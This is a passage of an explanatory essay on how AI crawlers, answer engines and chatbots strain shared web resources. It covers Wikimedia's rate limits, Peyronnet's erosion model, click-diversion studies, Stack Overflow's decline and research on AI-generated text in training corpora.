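The Foundation first published a policy for robots in 2009 and rewrote it in April 2025. The version in force at the end of that year, Wikitech's *Robot policy*, tells operators to use dumps where possible, obey robots.txt and identify their programs truthfully. A crawler reading ordinary pages should average fewer than 20 requests a second, with fewer than ten under way at once. It must wait if the server replies that it has sent too many requests. The Foundation may slow down programs that ignore the guidelines, and block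 those that keep evading limits or threaten the sites' stability.

Wikimedia limits image and video downloads to 25 megabits a second. At that speed, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would take about ten years to download. The limit matters to legitimate users. A participant at the May 2025 meeting said that Wikimedia Finland needed to download about a petabyte from Commons for a research project and expected the job to take three months. Heavy users can ask for an exemption.

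In 2026 the Foundation turned from guidelines to fixed quotas for its APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data directly. The announcement of 2 March, copied in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), put the share of API requests from unidentified sources at about 33%. The Foundation wanted to reduce that share and to keep capacity for people and for programs that serve its mission. It began with low limits on anonymous requests in March and planned higher ones for identified programs in April. MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* listed these quotas while the Foundation was still adjusting them:

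| Type of client | Requests per hour |
|---|---|
| Program known only by its IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection | 500 |
| Web browser without a login | 1,000 |
| Bot logged in to an account | 10,000 |
| Bot that editors have approved on any Wikimedia wiki | "very high" |
| Tool running on Wikimedia's own cloud servers | "very high" |
| Program the Foundation already knows well | "very high" |

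Fetching Wikipedia's 67 million articles one by one would take about 15 years at 500 requests an hour, or about nine months at 10,000 an hour. A scraper that spreads its requests across 1,000 IP addresses could do it in under six days without identifying itself, so the quotas work best against programs that do not try to hide.

API quotas cover only part of the problem. According to the notes from May 2025, most companies were scraping web pages instead of using the APIs, and the 50% growth in traffic came from scraping. Strict quotas could push some users towards scraping, so the Foundation is also working on a scheme to recognise trusted bots.

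Wikipedia's editors had rules for bots well before these quotas. Operators must disclose bots that edit articles and get the community's approval for them. Editors can see and reverse each change a bot makes. Crawlers leave no trace on the pages they read, so editors have no way to notice them or vote on them. Under the 2026 rules, approval to edit also lets a bot read far more than an unknown operator's program.

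The limits have affected some of the people the Foundation wanted to protect. In January 2026, according to the bug report *Wiki Education Dashboard being rate-limited for OAuth login and token fetching* (2026), the server began refusing login requests from software that supports students who edit Wikipedia. A Foundation engineer thought this happened because the software did not identify itself in the required format. In March, a volunteer, PMG (2026), complained that rate limits now heavily restricted every tool recommended in a 2024 talk on improving the descriptions of Commons files.

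### Can the Foundation punish overuse?

The Foundation meets some of the five conditions for penalties better than a manor did and others much worse. It counts requests and bytes automatically, while a reeve could not count sheep at night. But request counts are a poor measure of the strain on its servers, as the May outage showed, and the Foundation has only begun to work out how much traffic is too much. Participants at the 2025 meeting suggested setting an upper limit at the point where engineers have to step in. That is a sensible start, but it falls far short of the proper assessment of capacity that the High Court required of the Dartmoor council.

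Identifying users is harder. The Foundation has lists of approved bots and familiar programs, but most of its readers are anonymous, and it regards restricting access to Wikipedia as contrary to its mission. It therefore cannot treat everyone not on a list as unauthorized.

Identifying offenders is harder still. A program supplies its own name when it requests a page, and scrapers sometimes use the name of a well-known crawler. Wikitech's *Bot traffic* describes a partial remedy, in which a company publishes the IP addresses its crawler uses and Wikimedia downloads the list each day. This protects honest companies from impostors, but a scraper can avoid the check by posing as an ordinary browser. In the OpenAI case, the Foundation named the company five months after the outage, and OpenAI had trouble tracing its agents. Bot Mutiny reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a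 day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity.

The penalty is the weakest point. Wikimedia can refuse a request or block an address, but this only stops the crawling. In the ten-herder example, the reeve would be sending the extra animal home whenever he noticed it, without fining the owner. The owner would keep the gain from every day the animal went unnoticed, so he would have no reason to stop trying. A long block can also affect the wrong person, since the address may belong to someone else the next day.

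Bad publicity has had some effect. A Foundation employee told the 2025 meeting that more than 200 media outlets had covered the post on crawlers, and that the coverage had changed at least two or three conversations with large companies. Small, anonymous scrapers have less reason to worry about their reputation.

The Foundation owns the servers and can refuse requests without anyone's permission. Its legal authority is less certain. When someone at the meeting asked whether the robot policy was legally binding, the answer was yes, though it probably depended on the country. To get money from an offender, the Foundation would need a contract, like those it signs with customers of its paid service, or a lawsuit.

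Unlike the tenants of Northallerton, the heaviest users do not belong to the community whose resource they use. Foundation staff set the server limits, and volunteers can object at meetings and on mailing lists, but AI companies mostly have no part in either. Ostrom's small first penalty is therefore unlikely to work on them. A large company also does not always act as a single user. Petrillo and Müller found that several teams inside one company may collect the same data without knowing of each other's traffic.

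In its statement, the Foundation asked AI companies, at a minimum, to make their systems easy for nonprofit websites to identify and to let those sites choose how the systems interact with them. Lawmakers may add to the pressure on these companies. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, a news report for The Record, notes that senators from both parties had suggested the week before that AI companies should be liable for damage their agents cause. Such a law could make offenders pay, but the Foundation would still have to prove whose agents did the damage.

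## A model in which answer engines erode the web they read

A website can handle heavy crawling by buying more servers, but that cannot bring back readers lost to answer engines. An answer engine is a search service that writes an answer from the pages it has crawled, so users don't need to visit them. Google's version, AI Overviews, puts a generated summary above the ordinary search results, with links to some of its sources.

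The computer scientist Sylvain Peyronnet modeled this loss of readers mathematically in *When Search Eats the Web* (2026), the fullest formal version of the claim that AI companies overgraze the web. In the model, the engines take the place of Hardin's herders, and the resource they deplete is the income from visits, which pays for new pages.

### Volume, quality and extraction

Peyronnet treats all the pages still open to crawlers as a single stock, much as economists treat the fish in a lake. The stock's volume, N, measures usable content, so an outdated page counts for less. Its average quality, Q, runs from 0 to 1. The extraction rate, e, is the share of a page's value that the engine keeps without sending a visit back. At e = 0 the engine sends every reader to the source, like an old-fashioned search engine. At e = 1 it answers every question itself, and publishers get nothing.

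Each publisher has a quality, θ, also between 0 and 1. A publisher that lets the crawler in earns r(1 – e)θ, where r is the income that search visits bring per unit of quality. A publisher that shuts it out earns ωθ – κ, where ω is the income per unit of quality from alternatives such as subscriptions and licences, and κ is a fixed cost of leaving. Visits pay better than the alternatives when the engine takes nothing (e = 0), but when it takes everything (e = 1), the best publishers earn more by shutting the crawler out.

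### How extraction shrinks the web

In the paper's numerical example, r = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.3. The best publisher, with θ = 1, earns 1 – e by staying and 0.3 by leaving, so it leaves once e passes 0.7. A publisher with θ = 0.5 would earn 0.6 × 0.5 – 0.3 = 0 by leaving, so it stays however much the engine takes. As e rises above 0.7, the best publishers therefore leave first, and the average quality of those that remain falls. Subscriptions pay more than visits per unit of quality once e passes 0.4, but no publisher leaves until e passes 0.7 because the difference is too small to cover the cost of leaving.

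The publishers who stay earn less, so they produce less. Peyronnet writes the rate at which new content appears as n(e) = π r (1 – e) μ(e), where μ(e) is the total quality of the publishers still open and π is the amount of content they produce per unit of income. With the example's numbers, this is 0.6(1 – e) while every publisher stays. Once good publishers start to leave, μ(e) falls too, and the rate falls faster.

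Content also goes out of date sooner. Engines can summarise lasting information most easily, which gives publishers a reason to switch to live data, discussion and other content that readers must visit the site for but that soon loses its value. Peyronnet assumes that the rate of decay, λ(e), rises linearly with extraction. In the example it is 0.05 + 0.1e, so an engine that keeps half the value of each page doubles the rate of decay compared with no extraction.

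### The erosion threshold

These effects meet in one equation for the change in volume over time:

dN/dt = n(e) · N · (1 – N/K) – λ(e) · N

The first part is new content. It slows down as N approaches K, the most that readers' attention and the supply of topics could support. The second part is content going out of date. The volume stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at

N* = K · (1 – λ(e)/n(e))

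With no extraction, the web in this example settles at 1 – 0.05/0.6, or about 92% of its capacity. When e is 0.5, renewal falls to 0.3 and decay rises to 0.1, so the web settles at two-thirds of its capacity.

At some extraction rate, renewal only just covers decay and N* reaches zero. Peyronnet proves that exactly one such rate exists and calls it the erosion threshold. In the example it is about 0.738. Above it, the volume shrinks towards zero. At e = 0.8, renewal is about 0.07 and decay is 0.13, so content is lost faster than it is replaced at any volume.

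Crossing the threshold is reversible in the model, although the paper uses the word "extinct". The volume of web content never quite reaches zero, and it would grow back if extraction fell below the threshold again. Real publishers who have dismissed their staff may not recover so easily, so the model is probably too optimistic on this point.

### Competition between engines

A single engine that cares about its long-run returns has a reason to hold back, because it depends on the web's survival. In the example, its best rate is 0.537, well below the threshold. An engine that cares only about the quality of today's answers gains from every increase in e until good publishers begin to leave, so it raises e to at least 0.7. In this example it stops there, and a third of the web's capacity survives. With some other parameter values, it would go past the threshold.

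Peyronnet then divides the users' queries equally among m engines and has the web respond to the average of their rates. An engine that holds back gives up value on all its own queries but gets only 1/m of the benefit from the resulting healthier web, because everybody shares that benefit.

Suppose two engines both extract at a rate of 0.537, the best rate for the pair. If one raises its rate to 0.65, the average rises to about 0.59 and the web shrinks a little. That engine earns about 7% more than before, while the other earns 12% less. The second engine then has the same reason to raise its rate, and they settle at 0.615 each, where both earn over 5% less than they did at 0.537.

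The more engines there are, the closer they come to the threshold. The rates below are Peyronnet's, and the other columns follow from his formulas.

| Engines | Extraction rate | Surviving volume (share of capacity) | Engines' combined gain (one engine = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.537 | 0.63 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.615 | 0.52 | 95 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 0.36 | 74 |
| 50 | 0.724 | 0.14 | 28 |

The rate never crosses 0.738 in this version because the theorem assumes that every engine values the distant future as much as the present. Short-sighted engines do worse, and the paper proves that with enough of them (seven in the example), each does best by taking everything, whatever the others do. Even patient engines can get stuck, because once four or more are extracting everything, no single engine can revive the web by stopping.

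The theorem implies that breaking up a dominant search engine would make extraction worse, which is awkward for competition policy. Peyronnet notes that when engines differ in size, the result depends on how concentrated the market is. Google handles about 90% of searches worldwide, so in the model it has far more reason for restraint than one of fifty equal rivals would. The proof does not guarantee that Google will act on that reason.

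### What users would choose

So far the model counts only the engines' gains, and users might like direct answers enough to make the damage worthwhile. Peyronnet tests this by assuming, in the engines' favour, that users always prefer a direct answer to visiting a site, so for any given state of the web they would choose more extraction.

Users would still be better off in the long run with a lower rate of answers. One user's clicks make no difference to what publishers earn, so nobody gains by giving up the convenient answer, but everyone loses when the web behind the answers shrinks. Under the theorem, the best rate for users is at or below the best rate for society, which is at or below the best rate for a single engine. The three are equal only in special cases, such as when visits are worth nothing to users.

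The paper gives no figures for users' preferences. Using the example's other numbers, if a visit is worth half as much to users as a direct answer, the best rate for them is about 0.35, at which 78% of the web's capacity survives. With fifty engines, users would get about a fifth of the benefit they could have had.

Surveys of user satisfaction with AI search would continue to show that people like the direct answers even as the web declined. A regulator who relied on these surveys would keep approving more extraction until little of the web was left.

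### How much depends on the assumptions

Peyronnet proved the result from stated premises and did not fit the model to data. He chose the example's numbers so that good publishers would start leaving shortly before the collapse. The 0.738 is therefore not an estimate of how much extraction the real web can withstand.

The threshold changes considerably with small changes to the premises. The shift towards perishable content is the least supported premise, since the paper cites no measurement of it. Without that shift, the threshold in the example rises from 0.74 to about 0.83. The model also omits any help AI gives publishers. If AI tools doubled the content publishers produced per unit of income, the threshold would rise to about 0.80. Peyronnet also cites a rival model in which AI handles the easy contributions, people concentrate on the hard ones, and overall quality rises.

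The model's results also depend heavily on its quality scale, which assumes that a better page earns proportionally more from both visits and subscriptions. Many content farms make good money from poor pages, and if low quality can be profitable, the order in which publishers leave becomes less predictable.

Finally, the model applies a single extraction rate to every page. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, put 55,393 popular queries to Google between March and April 2026 and found an AI summary on 13.7% of the results pages. The share was 64.7% for queries worded as questions and 9.5% for the rest. A site that explains how to remove a stain is therefore more exposed than a site that people look up by name.

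The same study provides evidence on the premise that visits pay for content. At least 50.6% of the pages that the summaries cited carried display advertising, so those publishers lose income when they lose visits. The other pages have no such direct link between visits and income, although their publishers may sell subscriptions or goods.

### How many visits answer engines divert

The model assumes that answer engines replace visits. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They paid 1,065 American adults to install a Chrome extension for two weeks early in 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group used Google as normal, and a third group got Google's chatbot-like AI Mode for every search.

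Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked through to websites 0.38 times per search, 38% less than the 0.61 times for people whose overview the extension had hidden. The groups behaved alike on searches without an overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. In updated results, Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8%. At that rate, websites would get about ten fewer visits per 100 searches overall.

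The loss was largest for the top three results and when the overview appeared at the top of the page. People did not search more often to make up for it, and clicks on advertisements did not change. Links inside the overviews produced only about 8% of clicks. People who saw the overviews were no happier with their searches than those who did not, a worse result for the engines than the one assumed in the model.

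The experiment covered only desktop computers and paid volunteers who already used Google and Chrome, so the figure for phones may be quite different. The experiment's two weeks were also too short to show whether publishers respond by leaving or producing less. The results for AI Mode are less reliable, because many people in that group dropped out or found ways around it.

Earlier evidence also linked AI summaries to fewer clicks, but did not show that the summaries were the cause. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, found that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) cites these figures alongside the experiment. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), based on a month of browsing by 900 American adults, reports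 that people clicked the cited sources on about 1% of visits. Summaries may appear more often for simpler questions, where people would have clicked less anyway.

The most quoted estimate of the traffic a single site has lost to AI search summaries is 15%, but it has not held up. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared daily views of 52,262 English Wikipedia articles with views of the same articles in Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese and Indonesian. Google had introduced AI Overviews in the United States in spring 2024, months before it did so in India, Japan, Brazil and Indonesia. English views fell by about 15% relative to the others.

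The method exaggerated the difference. Average daily views of an English article fell by about 17%, from 1,458 to 1,216, but views in the other four editions also fell, by about 14% overall. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared the falls in absolute numbers, although English articles had started with nearly ten times as many views. They subtracted the other editions' loss of 20 views a day from the English loss of 242 and attributed the rest to Google's summaries. In proportional terms, the English fall was only about 3.5% deeper.

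A later version of the paper dropped this comparison. It counts only visits that come directly from search engines, compares English with German and French using roughly half a million articles for each, and measures changes in percentages. English search traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. The comparison with Japanese still gives 16.5%, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use it only to support the direction of the effect. Peyronnet cites the older 15%, as do Xu and colleagues.

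A fall of 5% is compatible with the experiment's 40%. Many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States, and Google shows overviews for only some searches, so the 5% is an average that includes many visits no summary could have affected. It also leaves out the other articles a reader would have opened after the first.

The Wikimedia Foundation reports a larger decline, but its figure is weaker evidence of the cause. According to Heise, human page views were about 8% lower in 2025 than in the same months of 2024, which the Foundation attributed to people getting information from chatbots, search engines and social media. Bots produced more than 88 billion views of Wikipedia in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center, so a modest change in how the Foundation identifies bots would alter the count of human views.

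Researchers at King's College London found no fall in the use of Wikipedia after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but growth was slower in languages where people could use ChatGPT than in other languages. This suggests chatbots had taken less from Wikipedia than its editors had feared, at least during the study period.

Some sites have lost far more. Xu and colleagues mention The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell 90% following the introduction of AI Overviews, and the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue. Search rankings change for many reasons, and cases like these become known because they are extreme.

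### Google's reply

Google disputes that the web is shrinking. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, its head of search, Reid (2025), wrote that total clicks from Google to websites were "relatively stable" compared with the year before. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where the user does not go straight back to the results. She said people now search more and ask longer questions, and traffic is moving between sites, towards forums, videos and first-hand reviews. She conceded that someone who wants the date of the next full moon may not click at all.

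She gave no figures. The later experiment contradicts the claim about quality, since visitors stayed as long and went back as often with or without the overviews. It is weaker evidence against the claim about total clicks. If people have been searching much more since 2024, Google's total could hold steady while each search sends fewer visits, and a two-week experiment would miss a change in habits that took two years. Even then, the gains would go to different sites from the ones losing traffic.

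Google has also criticized Pew's study, saying it used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the trade publication PPC Land. It disputes the Wikipedia study's use of search referrals as a measure, as Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

Google could do a good deal to end the argument by publishing its own click data. Nobody outside the company can count the visits that its summaries replace, so Agarwal and Sen had to put software on a thousand people's computers to estimate them. Site owners can learn a little by experiment. One site opted out of Google's AI features and estimated that they had been sending it 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). The site also saw a possible rise in clicks on its ordinary listings, so it may have lost less than 21% by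 leaving.

### Sites that do not live on advertising

Much of the web does not depend on earning money from visits. Volunteers write Wikipedia, universities pay most of the people who write research papers, and taxes pay for official statistics and weather records. In the model, no money from these sources goes into renewal. Donations are included only as income that a publisher gets whether or not it stays open, so they don't affect its decision to leave.

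Adding enough of this content to the equation removes the erosion threshold. Suppose volunteers and public bodies produce new material at a constant rate, however few people visit, and that this rate adds to n(e). In the example, visits support a renewal rate of 0.6 when there is no extraction, and decay at full extraction is 0.15. If the unpaid and publicly funded material renewed the web at a rate above 0.15, a quarter of what visits support without extraction, the web would be smaller but would survive even at full extraction.

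That calculation assumes volunteers do not care whether anyone reads their work, but many do. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that a larger audience gives Wikipedia's contributors more reason to write and maintain articles, though they do not measure how the lost visits affected editing. For a volunteer site, r in the model could stand for recognition and new editors instead of money, and extraction would reduce those too. Nobody has measured the size of that reduction, and it could take years to appear.

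Academic and state-funded pages are probably the least exposed. A statistics office does not lose its budget when an answer engine quotes the inflation rate, but a small archive that justifies its grant with visitor numbers might lose funding. Researchers want readers and citations, and an answer that names their paper gives them some of what they want without a visit.

These sites would also respond differently from commercial publishers. Wikipedia has no subscriptions to fall back on and little reason to replace its articles with live data. If the best commercial publishers leave, public and volunteer sites will make up more of what remains, so the open web need not fill up with low-quality pages as Peyronnet expects. But it would be short of work that only paid staff produce regularly, such as local news and product tests.

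Peyronnet proposes seven remedies, from a minimum number of visits returned to sources to payment for crawling. He points out that paying publishers does not remove each engine's reason to extract more than its rivals, so the engines would also have to extract less. By his theorem, they would gain if they all did this, as commoners gained from limits on grazing, but an engine that did it alone would lose.

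## Stack Overflow and the fall in public questions and answers

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, received about 109,000 new questions in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. In September 2026 it received fewer than 1,000. The old answers are still online, so any damage comes from people posting less.

### How asking for help builds an archive

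On Stack Overflow, a programmer whose code fails posts a description of the fault. Volunteers reply, readers vote on the replies, and the programmer marks the one that worked. Good answers earn their writers points and badges. The page stays online, so the next person with the same fault can find it through a search engine. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) puts the archive at roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Their licences let anyone copy them with credit, and AI developers have copied them. Meta trained LLaMA, one of the last major models whose makers documented its training data, partly on Stack Overflow and its sister sites.

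A programmer who gets help on Stack Overflow also leaves a public page for later readers, whether or not the programmer cares about them. A chatbot can give the same help without producing the page. Nobody else sees the exchange or corrects a wrong answer, and only the AI company can learn from it.

Suppose a public answer is worth 1 to the programmer who asked and 0.1 to each of 50 later readers, while a chatbot's quicker answer is worth 1.2 to the programmer. A programmer who asks the chatbot instead gains 0.2, and the readers lose 5 in total. As in Hardin's pasture, one person's gain is smaller than the group's loss, although here nobody has taken anything. But if the chatbot can also answer those 50 readers, they lose little or nothing. How much they lose therefore depends on whether chatbots can solve new problems without new public pages to learn from.

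### The first estimate

The first main estimate of ChatGPT's effect came from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared weekly posts (questions and answers) on Stack Overflow with those on four similar sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. They chose the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. They chose Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow because the free version of ChatGPT at the time was poor at advanced mathematics.

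Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group changes than another. It removes the ordinary difference in size between the sites and the effect of anything that touches all of them in the same week, such as a holiday. The data ran from January 2022 to the end of May 2023.

Stack Overflow's posts fell by an average of 15% relative to the comparison sites over the six months after ChatGPT's release, with a margin of error from roughly 5% to 24%. The gap grew as more people started using ChatGPT, and settled at about 25% by the end of April 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and her colleagues call 25% a lower bound, because some users of the comparison sites were probably turning to ChatGPT too. In raw numbers, weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in half a year, a drop that would have taken nearly three years at the earlier rate of decline.

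They also tested whether ChatGPT had replaced only poor questions. If it had, the share of questions with more negative than positive votes should have fallen, but it stayed flat. Posts fell by about 22% among people who had posted between 1 and 100 times before, by 15% among those who had posted more often, and by only 8% among first-time posters. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch and colleagues found a similar overall fall, of about 20% within 15 weeks, but a sharp drop among new users. Nobody has settled that disagreement, which matters because new users are the people who later answer questions.

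The fall was steepest for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had the most training data. This is good evidence that people were replacing the site with the chatbot, since there is no obvious reason why a general loss of interest in Stack Overflow would follow the amount of training data.

### From decline to near silence

The comparison is no longer valid after mid-2023, because other models became available in Russia and China and chatbots improved at mathematics. Later figures therefore show the site's decline but cannot isolate its cause. The table lists PPC Land's yearly question counts alongside the share of developers who reported using AI tools, which comes from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

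| Year | New questions | Developers using AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,184,000 | – |
| 2020 | 1,855,000 | – |
| 2022 | 1,336,000 | – |
| 2023 | 789,000 | 44% |
| 2024 | 399,000 | 62% |
| 2025 | 109,000 | 79% |

The fall continued in 2026. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives 1,019 questions for August and 969 for September, based on a query of the site's public database in late October. The September figure is about 32 questions a day, compared with nearly 6,700 a day at the peak in March 2014. Monthly figures vary with the date of the query, and published counts for December 2025 range from about 3,300 to 4,200.

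These counts leave out deleted questions and do not measure how many people still read the site. In an October 2026 post quoted by Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's head of community replied to reports of the site's death by saying that critics were confusing a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of the knowledge itself. That is a fair answer about the archive, but a weaker one about software released since 2023, which the archive covers much more thinly.

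### Other causes of the fall

Activity on Stack Overflow peaked eight years before ChatGPT's release, and yearly questions fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022. One common explanation is strict moderation. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met an obstacle such as closure, no response or unexplained negative votes. Another explanation is saturation. Once someone has answered a common question well, later programmers can search for the answer, and moderators close repeated questions. This kind of decline does little harm, because the answers are already public.

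Neither explanation accounts for why the decline sped up. The site lost 39% in six years, then 92% of the remainder in the next three. Saturation should also have reduced the share of questions on popular topics before 2022, but Han and colleagues, who studied more than two million questions, found no such shift in a comparison window from 2019 to 2022.

Poleg notes in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that moderators went on strike in 2023 over the site's policy on AI-generated content, and that later policy changes may also have affected posting. The strike cannot explain the 25% fall, which came before it, but it may have contributed to later losses. AI was probably the main cause of the collapse, and years of unfriendly treatment made it easier for people to leave.

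On Reddit, by contrast, requests for information did not fall by more than 3.4% in the months after ChatGPT's release, according to *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026). Programmers can test a chatbot's answer by running the code, while people who ask on Reddit may also want company or someone's personal experience.

### Harder questions, fewer answerers

The questions that remain are harder. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions, after checking the model against human graders. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. This is compatible with the flat voting scores in the earlier study, since hard and simple questions can be equally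 well written.

The number of advanced questions appears to have fallen even as their share grew. Across 30 programming languages, the total number of questions fell to about a fifth of what the earlier trend predicted. If the share of advanced questions grew 3.6-fold, their number was still 28% below trend (0.2 × 3.6 = 0.72). The raw counts suggest a much bigger drop, from roughly 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 to 2,000 in December 2025, if the Python shares hold for the whole site.

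The supply of answers has also shrunk. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had mostly asked questions with people who had mostly answered them, in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. The regular answerers posted fewer answers after the release, but askers accepted a larger share of them.

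Kim and colleagues also report that regular askers began to post more answers on average, but that average covers only those still active. By their count, after ChatGPT's release 4,506 regular askers who had previously answered questions stopped doing so, and only 611 started. The number who answered any questions fell from about 7,300 to 3,400.

### Why Gans expects better answers

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) argues in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* that AI need not cut off its own supply of new material. He models a site where contributors see a question in turn and either answer it or leave it for the next person. Each contributor values having the answer available, whoever writes it, and gets an extra reward, such as reputation, for writing it. Because answering takes effort, contributors are tempted to wait for someone else to do it.

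A contributor answers only if the personal cost is below a threshold, ĉ, at which answering and waiting are equally attractive:

αV + u – (C + ĉ) = αV · δq / (1 – (1 – q)δ)

Here αV is the contributor's benefit from having the answer available, u is the reward for writing it, C is the basic difficulty of the question, q is the chance that the next person will answer, and δ measures patience. The left side is the gain from answering now, and the right side is the value of waiting.

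Suppose personal costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, αV is 0.6, the reward exactly covers C, and δ is 0.9. The threshold is then about 0.21. If a chatbot answers every question with a personal cost below 0.10, the next person is less likely to answer the remaining questions, so waiting is less attractive. The threshold rises to about 0.25, and contributors answer harder questions.

The improvement Gans describes is that more questions now get answers, from people or AI. But the chance that the next contributor will answer falls from 21% to 15%, and questions that go to the chatbot are not added to the public archive. If AI can answer everything that people would have answered, human contributions stop altogether. Gans still counts this as a gain because users get their answers.

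Gans names two ways his result could fail. The reward u could fall if fewer visitors are left to award reputation, or if contributors resent working for AI companies. The site could also lose too much advertising income to stay open.

### Why Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar fear collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a different account of why people contribute. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a programming language works, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as why a program crashes on a particular server. People work to solve their own problems and, in doing so, add a little to general knowledge. Each addition is too small to benefit the person who makes it.

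AI in the model gives accurate advice about the person's own situation, so people make less effort and general knowledge receives less. General knowledge also goes out of date. If X is the precision of what the community knows, E the information added by this period's learning, and s the speed at which the world changes, then:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + E) + s

With s = 0.5 and E = 1, a stock of 1 stays at 1. If AI halves E and nothing else changes, the stock settles at about 0.78. But people gain less from learning when there is less general knowledge to build on, so they reduce their effort again, and the stock falls further.

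Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for learning. If a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by less than 4%, the stock of general knowledge shrinks but settles above zero. If it cuts effort by more than 4%, general knowledge collapses when it starts below a tipping point, and once AI is accurate enough, it collapses from any starting point. The AI's advice is then useless too, because people lack the general knowledge to use it.

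Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the response, and nobody knows whether programmers are on the dangerous side of 4%. Their model allows for AI that makes its own discoveries, which keeps the stock above zero. Programming is a likely field for this, because an AI can test its code by running it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that their model has no overlapping generations, so older people never pass knowledge on to younger ones. He argues that including overlapping generations would change the conclusions about stability.

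### Where the two models part

The dispute is about whether AI leaves people with a reason to contribute. In Gans's model, contributors want the answer to be available and enjoy the credit for writing it. Questions the chatbot can't answer return to the public site, where contributors have more reason than before to answer them. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, public knowledge is an unrewarded by-product of private effort, so it shrinks when that effort does. Public knowledge also decays in their model, whereas an answer in Gans's model never goes out of date.

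The evidence from Stack Overflow supports parts of both accounts. Easy questions moved to the chatbot first, as Gans assumed. But the number of hard questions also fell, and regular answerers contributed less, which looks more like the fall in reward that he treated as an exception. The drop in hard questions does not disprove his account, because models have become much better at programming since 2023 and may have answered many of them.

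### What could bring contributors back

A limit on scraping would probably do little for Stack Overflow. AI companies already have the archive, and they also train their models on software manuals and published code. Programmers choose a chatbot because it is quick and does not close their questions, and limiting crawlers would not change that. The five conditions for penalties do not help either, since a person who asks a chatbot breaks no rule.

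A limit could help indirectly if volunteers resent the use of their work, or if it gave the site more power to charge for data, as it already charges OpenAI. But a limit that also kept out search engines could do harm. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, pooling people's knowledge more widely makes collapse less likely, so blocking search engines would make it more likely.

Gans shows that paying for answers is less effective than it seems, because higher pay makes every contributor more likely to answer, which gives each one more reason to wait for somebody else. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a temporary ban on AI advice tailored to the individual, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. This would make a useful tool worse for everyone in order to prevent a collapse that may not happen.

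With the more promising remedies, getting help would again leave a public record. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots send people to a human community when a problem is new or the model's knowledge is out of date, and that sites credit testing, corrections and first-hand experience as well as accepted answers. With the user's consent, a chatbot could also remove private details from a solved problem and publish it for others to check. This would take the programmer almost no effort, but the AI company would have to share data that its competitors could use.

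## AI-generated text in training corpora and the model collapse experiments

AI developers train language models largely on text from the public web, and a growing share of that text comes from language models. In Hardin's terms this is pollution, and it could harm both the people who read the pages and the developers who train new models on them. Developers risk model collapse, in which models lose quality and variety as each generation trains on the output of earlier ones. Its severity depends on how much AI text there is and whether developers keep the human text they already have.

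### How much of the web is AI-generated

The largest study uses Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has crawled the public web regularly since 2008 and supplies much of the text in training corpora. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 of the archive's snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that a language model had written or edited text on 24% of the pages in the last snapshot, with a range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share was about 11% in January 2025 and has since risen by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 in the two years before.

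Such studies rely on detectors, programs that score a text by how closely it resembles known AI writing. A detector wrongly flags some human pages and misses some AI pages. If it flags a share F of all pages, a share f of the human ones and a share s of the AI ones, then:

true share of AI pages = (F – f) / (s – f)

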